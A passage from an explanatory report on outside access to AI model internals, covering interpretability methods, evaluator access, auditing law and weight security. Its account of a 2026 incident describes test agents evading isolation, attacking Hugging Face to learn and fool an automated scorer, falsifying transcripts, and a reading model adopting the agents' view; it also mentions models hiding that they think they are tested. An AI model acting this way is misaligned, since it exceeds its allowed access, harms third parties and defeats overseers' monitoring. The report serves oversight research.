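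Some of the failures occur because the graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model moved information from one place to another. When Haiku was asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature active just after option B, but it didn't show how Haiku had recognised 1945 as the right date. Graphs of a hiring tool may well have the same problem, since scoring an application means matching passages of a CV with requirements elsewhere in the prompt, which is largely what attention is for.

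The graphs also omit features that stayed inactive, even when their inactivity determined the answer. Haiku has features that make it decline a question it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why Haiku invented a fact about a familiar person would require knowing what switched those features off.

When the method works, it is quick. Lindsey and colleagues write that a trained person can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two, though validation can take longer. The main obstacle to explaining a disputed decision would therefore be the method's success rate rather than the labour involved. A success rate of a quarter may be optimistic for the warehouse applicant, because her prompt contained a CV, a job description and hiring guidelines, and graphs grow with prompt length.

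### What developers published in 2026

Fully explaining how a model works has since become less of a priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour and investigating incidents.

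One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are putting less of their reasoning into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, black-box checks will become less informative, and the developer's private access to the model's internals will matter more.

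Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release shows what a developer can find from the inside. Anthropic used natural-language autoencoders, which had done well in an auditing game. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains that one copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description. A close match means that the description carried much of the original information, though the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. The audit found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this down. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods that were independent of each other, but the same company had chosen and applied all of them.

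System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, now cover the models' internals too. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes large-scale monitoring of the model's activations on transcripts from reinforcement learning. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of this work, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the features that Anthropic found with a sparse autoencoder trained on a snapshot of the model from late in training.

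Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 devotes about four of its more than 200 pages to white-box analyses. These appear in a part about how far readers can rely on the company's own assessment of the model's alignment. According to the card, Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and outside testers contributed some. Other research has examined models already in use. An April 2026 study in the Transformer Circuits Thread found that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 affect what it writes.

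These investigations concern traits and incidents that worry the developer. Developers have little reason to assign researchers to the case of an applicant rejected by a customer of a customer.

Outsiders can check very little of this work. They can browse the published graphs of Haiku and try the same methods on other models, but they cannot repeat an intervention on Haiku or Opus 4.6 because only Anthropic holds the weights. Even results that depend only on outputs can be hard to reproduce. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card, some of which depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks.

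Some disclosures count in the company's favor. Lindsey and colleagues volunteered their one-in-four success rate and wrote that their method would quite possibly miss the computation that matters in a safety audit. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. But a company defending itself against a claim is in a different position from researchers admitting failures in a paper.

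### Open models and hosted experiments

With an open-weight model, a sceptic can download the weights and repeat the experiment. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, count this among the main benefits of open release, since it lets outsiders test what a developer says about a model's abilities and safety. They add that reproducing the training would also take the data and the training code. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, releases open models and so has an interest in the argument, but the point about replication is hard to dispute.

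In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity and then published. Testing the outputs of such a model would show only that it now gets the answers wrong. Shone and Dunlap examined individual neurons and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

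A replacement model, unlike the model's own neurons, has to be trained, which can be expensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder for Google's open model Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100, a standard AI chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. At a rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $630 and $11,500. The transcoder for Haiku had six times as many features as the one for the larger Gemma and trained on more than five times as much text. On the same basis, it would have needed over 120,000 hours, or about $370,000, even if Haiku is no bigger than the larger Gemma.

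Most researchers don't have to train these tools themselves, because others have released trained ones. In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's fellows programme, working with the nonprofit Decode Research, published a library for making attribution graphs of open models, starting with versions of Gemma and Llama that have 1 or 2 billion parameters. People can also make and explore the graphs on the public website Neuronpedia. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind released in December 2025, supplies sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. Google stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural-language autoencoders for several open models.

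The Jacobian lens, a newer and simpler tool, uses averaged gradients to identify the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved it by discarding the noisier gradients, and published the code with a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B.

Running a very large model is a separate expense. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten H100s can hold. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, hosts models of this size for other researchers. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, using the NNsight software library to mark which activations to read and which to overwrite. The service runs the experiment on its own machines and returns the results.

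The service thus gives its users what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. The weights are public, but the procedure doesn't require that, so a developer could offer the same service for a closed model.

The detailed tools still cover only models much smaller than the largest open ones. Gemma Scope 2 and the Qwen demonstration cover models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the auditing and lie-detection experiments used open models of up to about 70 billion. Z.AI has released an open model with a trillion parameters.

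### Can an open model stand in for a closed one?

Open models have been catching up with closed ones in ability. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that put open models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. According to the paper, later releases were mixed, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek closed the gap but Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations.

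Such estimates compare what models can do, but models can produce the same outputs in different ways. The two lending networks, for example, gave most applicants identical scores but computed them differently. Whether an open model can stand in for a closed one depends on whether both use the same mechanisms.

Some findings about one model clearly hold in others. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses some features that work like entries in a lookup table, so that numbers ending in 6 and 9 promote an answer ending in 5, and other features that estimate the total. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar rules of thumb in other models. They also cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that many circuits stayed consistent during training and across model sizes.

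Other mechanisms seem to differ between models. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active in Haiku before it began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made it end the line with "habit". Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes like this in about half of the poems they examined. Earlier research that they cite had found no evidence of planning in small models and tentative signs that larger ones look further ahead. Someone studying a small open model in place of Haiku could easily have concluded that Haiku doesn't plan its rhymes.

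Even a deliberate copy can differ from its original, as the Llama version of the auditing-game model did in its response to prompting tricks.

A mechanism that recurs in several open models is good evidence of how language models tend to work, but a rejected applicant wants to know how one particular model scored her. Suppose an expert runs the warehouse applicant's CV through a leading open model, finds that the model represents her as ill, and sees the score rise when that representation is suppressed. The result would show that a language model can do what she suspects the hiring model did. It would also tell the expert which experiment to request from the hiring model's developer and roughly what it would cost. American courts have been more willing to order disclosure when experts could be that specific. But the developer could still answer, perhaps correctly, that its own model responded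 only to the missing experience.

The applicant would be much better off if the vendor had built its tool on an open-weight model. Her expert could then examine the weights used to score her, provided the vendor said which version it had used. If the vendor had fine-tuned the model, the expert would need the altered weights, which could still be a trade secret. An expert who obtained them could usefully compare them with the public original. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

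### Why it matters who does the explaining

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested two strategies for explaining a neural network. A researcher can find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what it does, or start with a candidate algorithm and look for the part of the network that carries it out. Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to check every candidate, and neither strategy led to a single answer. Several algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

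A disinterested researcher in this position can report all the valid explanations. A developer facing a discrimination claim has a motive to report the most convenient one, and it could do so without saying anything false. Suppose the hiring model lowers a score if it represents either missing experience or illness, and that the gap in the applicant's CV triggers both. Patching experiments would give these results:

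| Starting point | Change to the activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CV without the gap (63) | Add "missing experience" | 54 |
| CV without the gap (63) | Add "illness" | 54 |
| CV with the gap (54) | Remove "missing experience" | 54 |
| CV with the gap (54) | Remove "illness" | 54 |
| CV with the gap (54) | Remove both | 63 |

The developer could truthfully tell a court that missing experience is enough to bring the score down to 54, and that removing the model's representation of illness makes no difference. Most judges would take this to mean that illness played no part. But the whole table shows that illness alone would have been enough to get her rejected.

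Researchers also make choices within each experiment. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one where it had the greatest effect. They grouped features by hand, because the features were often narrower than the concepts of interest. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. An expert looking for "illness" in the hiring model would also have to decide which of many narrow features to include, and could leave out one that responds to long absences from work. Such choices are normal in exploratory research, but in a legal dispute each gives the developer some room to get a more favorable result.

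The usual reply is that interventions rule explanations out, so honest testing leaves far fewer of them than the theory suggests. The table supports this, because the convenient account fails once someone runs all five experiments. Sometimes one intervention is nearly decisive. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered only 48.1% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly when the setting suggested that answering might cause harm. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, raised this to 93% by adjusting a single feature connected with refusal. They presented the work as preliminary, but the result makes it hard to maintain that Haiku didn't know the answers.

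Other safeguards limit the freedom to choose. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature names and groups before measuring the effects of suppressing them, so they couldn't redraw a group to suit the result. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. For the hiring model, that could mean testing whether each representation is sufficient to lower the score and whether it is necessary, which would have exposed the second route.

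Replication by another team also helps, particularly with a different method. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition by looking for repeating patterns in how models represent numbers, and described an algorithm that works like a set of clocks. Ameisen and colleagues think their own features show essentially the same method at high and low precision, although some features don't fit the clock description. So two teams with no stake in the answer reached mostly matching accounts, and their remaining disagreement is public.

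This reply is convincing for open-weight models, where anyone who doubts an explanation can run the missing experiments. With a closed model, the developer decides which interventions to run and which results to publish, and a rival team can test the developer's explanation only if the developer grants access.

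## Outside researchers inside a developer: the Hugging Face breach investigation

Developers sometimes give outside researchers access. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate an attack by its own models. It had been running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but many found a way to communicate, and in July hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

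Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. Their findings appeared on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Other advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped check what the models had done inside the two companies' networks, according to OpenAI (2026).

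### Six days and seven questions

The agreement of 29 July allowed for two days at OpenAI's offices. METR's first report to the company raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, so OpenAI invited the researchers back for two more days, and then for another two after their second report. They agreed to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them for anything besides testing?
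- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

METR had suggested close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post about investigating such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The post also proposed asking whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement left out these questions, along with OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept compromising its infrastructure after 13 July.

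| Subject | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 1.2 million entries from the main message board, containing over 70,000 messages and files |
| Agents' transcripts | About 1,300, including the models' written reasoning |
| Main model (about 95% of the agents involved) | No queries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Queries, with some safeguards off |
| OpenAI's infrastructure | No direct access, but they could request data |
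| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

The investigators had generous outside-the-box access, but they couldn't prompt the main model, so their access to the model itself was less than black-box. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't query the model either, because the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it after the incident. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy, someone could still examine the model later.

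### What the terms let them establish

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents mainly aimed to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. Some also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the entries the investigators found were small, obvious experiments.

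All this rests on records that OpenAI supplied, so it matters whether they were complete. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion. That set probably contains too many attackers, and it can't be used to estimate what share of the agents on the message board took part. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for their authors in the transcripts. If a tenth of all messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, about ten of the 100 would have had no match. METR concluded that the agents in its data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

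That is a good check on the transcripts, although OpenAI had supplied the messages too. The investigators had to take OpenAI's word on some points. For example, OpenAI told them that no critical steps had occurred between 26 June and 6 July, a period for which they saw almost no records.

The investigators also had too little time. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it read about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

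The answer to the seventh question shows most clearly how the researchers were limited by not having the main model. They inferred from the records that perhaps 30 to 40% of the test's targets can't be attacked in the intended way, and that an agent with an impossible task starts looking for ways to cheat. This explanation is plausible, but giving the same model only solvable tasks and counting how many agents still cheated would have tested it more directly. Karvonen and colleagues established causes in much this way, with only black-box access.

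The researchers were even less able to give a mechanistic explanation, because the transcripts contain only what the agents wrote and did. If an agent wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined in, someone would have to read and change the model's activations to find out whether it represented the attack as forbidden and whether that representation affected its choice.

### What OpenAI could remove

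The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some quantities and some background on how it had trained and used the main model.

The public report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Such statements are useful because an outsider who can't publish a secret can still tell readers whether one is missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims.

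Some readers thought these terms disqualified the report. In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one wrote that the report could not count as independent in any sense, since OpenAI could edit it and could refuse access next time. Another objected that the team was far too small and its questions too narrow. The claim that the report is not independent in any sense goes too far, given how much of it is unflattering to OpenAI and how fully it describes its own limits. The point about future access is harder to answer. The commenter who raised it proposed legislation that would force companies to accept an investigation after a sufficiently severe incident.

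### What other outsiders received

Six days at a developer's offices is not unusually short for the field. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025.

Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. Ruberry reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026). The Foreign Office said in a written answer on 3 December that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Both can be true if the institute tests most but not all of those models.

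The American institute, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that CAISI focuses largely on national security and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, not an independent evaluator. It may also be losing some independence from politicians. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

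METR has had the most varied access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared models and non-public information. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* reported that one METR researcher and one Redwood researcher had three weeks of deep access at OpenAI. That month Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices on company equipment. Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) describes their access to internal systems as comparable to an employee's. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

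Redactions soon caused a dispute over another METR report, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material could help other developers move faster, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December.

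Byrne's second request resembles a protective order. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is a reason not to publish the text, and is a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that offers to keep it confidential. When Northpointe made a similar argument about COMPAS, a judge could still let the expert read the models. In the letter, Byrne asks for the report but does not order Anthropic to hand it over.

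### Proposals for access

Charnock and colleagues think that "access" covers too many things at once. They separate access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, which in current practice runs from nothing before release to more than 20 business days. They then combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
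| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit any of these levels, because the investigators had a great deal of information but no access to the main model. This is a good reason to report each kind of access separately. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for finding dangerous capabilities. After a minor update that warrants only AL1 for that purpose, a model could still reject a job applicant for a reason that nobody can find without AL3.

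The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lowest of the four, AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice. As a near-term goal for the leading developers, they recommend AAL-2, where auditors get more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An auditor working at a high assurance level would not have accepted OpenAI's assurance about the missing days in June and July without a way to check it.

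They also want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them change. This would matter for mechanistic explanations, since an explanation of one version of a hiring model may be wrong about the next version.

Developers have taken up embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company for an extended period, more readily than other proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said in September 2026 that they would welcome it. In response, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, listed conditions, as reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Their experiments suggest that the outside auditors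 could do some audits well with enough queries and computing power.

Being embedded would help an evaluator explain a model mechanistically only if they could run interventions on it. Employee-level access doesn't guarantee this, because good security practice keeps weights from most employees too. When METR's staff moved into Anthropic, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. An embedded team could easily have the expertise, but nobody outside the company can repeat its tests.

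### Who selects, pays and can dismiss the outsider

| Arrangement | Who selects the outsider | Who pays | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcotest code review | Each side chose its own | Each side | The court that ordered the review |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | METR took no fee, but accepted API credits | OpenAI |
| British institute's tests | The government | The government | The developer, by not submitting a model |
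| Audits as Brundage and colleagues propose | The developer, on standard terms that stop it shopping for a favourable auditor | Unsettled, with alternatives to payment by the developer | The developer, though a separate body could also revoke the auditor's accreditation |

METR refuses fees, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it still depends on developers for access, which an evaluator of closed models needs as much as money. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and that both had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. A month earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

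According to Reuters' sources, the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to a rival. One possible safeguard was to have the company's employees watch the evaluators work, but the New Jersey judges in *Pickett* thought that surveillance by a company would impede a review of its code. Another was to stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems a more reasonable way to protect secrets, but it would leave an evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

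Trade secrets are also hard to separate from findings. One of Reuters' sources said the information developers most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The description of how OpenAI trained its main model is a likely example, since it might both help a competitor and help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body of their own to test models before release. The proposal follows an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, modelled on the American securities industry's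 self-regulator. Such a body could stop a company from choosing its own evaluator, but the companies together might still control the body.

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics also attack the independence of some evaluators because of their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a potential catastrophe. A person who distrusts that movement won't trust an evaluator just because it takes no money from OpenAI.

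#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders also need employees who will talk to them. The METR team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and relied on them to understand what was in the data. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of his job. The three wrote that they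 feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

The public accounts don't settle who is right. But even a legitimate rule about sensitive information can leave staff unsure what they may tell an evaluator, and unsure employees will probably say less. An access agreement could reduce this problem by listing what staff may discuss and committing the company not to punish them for discussing it.

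### What the law requires

Nearly all the access described so far was voluntary. A few laws and proposals go further, but most of them are about documents.

| Law or code | Who gets access | What it reaches | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | National market surveillance authorities | Documentation and data for high-risk systems, and source code as a last resort | Article 78 |
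| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission, or independent experts it appoints | A general-purpose model, through an API or other technical means, including source code | Article 78 |
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators that a signatory appoints | "Appropriate" access to the model and information about it | Agreed with the evaluator |
| California's SB 53 | The public and state officials | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of some incidents | The developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes |
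| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Auditors | Audits of frontier AI companies | Depends on the final text |

Under Article 74, an authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests based on the documentation and data have proved insufficient. The article doesn't mention weights, which is a serious omission for language models because their source code reveals little. Annex VII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, can give a certification body access to a trained model and its relevant parameters, but that procedure is mainly for biometric systems. The provider of a hiring tool does its own internal check instead.

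Article 92 is the only one of these laws that is already in force and clearly covers the internals of a closed model. It allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model to check its provider's compliance or to investigate systemic risks. The article's phrase "technical means" is broad enough to cover experiments on activations that run on the provider's own machines. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

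Neither purpose in Article 92 includes explaining a decision to the person it affected. The rejected warehouse applicant may have an indirect route to an explanation. Under Article 75 as adopted, a national authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The authority might then learn why the hiring tool scored her as it did. But Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, and source code in particular, so she might hear only whether the tool complied with the law.

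The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, and developers sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks commit to outside evaluation unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues criticise the code for not defining "appropriate" access. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If they are right, a developer can follow best practice while giving its evaluator only black-box access.

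California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives outsiders no access to a model. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The Hugging Face breach didn't trigger the reporting duty, as Goyal and colleagues note, because the definition of an incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Developers that redact a trade secret from a published document must describe the redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The description is a little like METR's statement about redactions, except that the developer writes it.

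SB 53 also protects safety staff who report serious dangers, but only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so the law wouldn't obviously protect an employee punished for talking to one.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced in the House in July 2026 and backed by OpenAI, would add federal audit requirements for frontier developers. These requirements could make outside review routine, but an auditor who can read only policies and test reports can't check a mechanistic explanation. For that, the law or its standards would have to give auditors the right to run experiments on the model.

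### Security as a reason to refuse

Developers' strongest argument against wider access is that someone might steal the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer, including bribing employees and exploiting software flaws. It recommended keeping weights on fewer machines and giving fewer people access to them. Giving an outside evaluator a copy would increase both numbers. A leaked test result usually does limited damage, but developers can't recall a stolen copy of the weights.

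Two incidents in October 2026 made the worry more concrete. TechSpot reported the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reported that AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that its weights were not exposed and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

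Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that earlier in the year, attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models. A thief could use that key to run up a bill, but someone who stole a closed model's weights from an evaluator would have the whole product.

These are good reasons not to hand out copies, but most of the experiments an outsider needs can run on the developer's own machines, with only the results leaving. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each fills a file of 1,000 gigabytes, while the scores from a few hundred patching runs would fill a few kilobytes. If the developer limited the evaluator to one megabyte of results a day, sending out the whole file would take about 2,700 years.

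A limit like that would restrict some methods. If the model has 100 layers with 10,000 activations each, a prompt of 3,000 tokens produces about six gigabytes of activations, so an evaluator couldn't copy them off the developer's machines. But they could train the probe on those machines and receive only its accuracy and predictions. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of structured access, along with ordinary precautions such as temporary accounts, logs of visitors' activity and confidentiality agreements. They acknowledge that the precautions take up staff time, which is probably a bigger obstacle for a single disputed decision than for a major release.

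Remote experiments don't protect every secret. Evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally pass on what they learn, and an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or turn off its safeguards might learn how to misuse it. These risks justify vetting evaluators and checking what they publish, but not refusing every experiment. Evaluators would also have to trust the developer to run the right model, though secure hardware might help solve this problem.

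OpenAI's main model raises a different security concern, because the model itself attacked another company. OpenAI could reasonably refuse to run it again with tools and network access, but an investigator wouldn't need to let it act. The developer could use an isolated machine to feed the model a stored transcript up to the point where an agent decided to join the attack, then test which activations affected that choice.

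## How a court could have a closed model examined

OpenAI invited in the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, but a court can order access without a developer's consent. In copyright suits, American courts have already made AI developers open a good deal of confidential material to inspection. The plaintiffs, who include authors, newspapers and film studios, accuse developers of copying their works to train models, so they have mostly asked about training data and outputs. Even so, these inspections are the closest thing to a precedent for examining a closed model's weights.

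### What the copyright suits have opened

In September 2024, authors including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates agreed with OpenAI on terms for inspecting its training data. Futurism described this as the first time the company had let an outsider see the data. According to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), the authors' representatives had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log, then read the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer with no network connection. They could take notes but not copy any data into them. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported on 1 October that a magistrate judge had adopted the terms.

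Anthropic agreed on a similar protocol with the authors suing it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025) equips the inspection computer with the programming language Python and four packages for handling tables, calculating and analysing text. Anthropic would add other tools on reasonable request if the inspectors needed them to view and search the material. These terms suit someone looking for pirated books, but they don't provide for the weights, the AI chips to run them, or the software to overwrite values in the middle of a computation, all of which an expert would need to patch activations.

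Working on the developer's machines has its own risks. In the New York Times' suit, OpenAI set up two virtual machines (simulated computers on its own hardware) where the newspapers' lawyers could search the training data. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) report in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that one of the machines lost all the newspapers' programs and search results. The Times, which had spent over 150 hours on the work, blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed mishandling of the system. OpenAI later took on more of the search, looking for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching sequences of six words, so the newspapers had to rely on it to search properly.

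Confidentiality orders in these suits sort material into tiers, and weights don't fit neatly into any of them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), from the authors' cases against OpenAI, reserves its strictest tier for code, formulas, specifications and schematics that describe "the algorithms or structure of software or hardware designs". The definition doesn't mention weights, but if a developer persuaded the judge that they belong there, up to three outside experts could see them on a computer with no link to any other machine. A model that needs several linked machines couldn't run on it. The order also caps printouts at 50 consecutive pages, a limit that makes sense for source code but not for weights.

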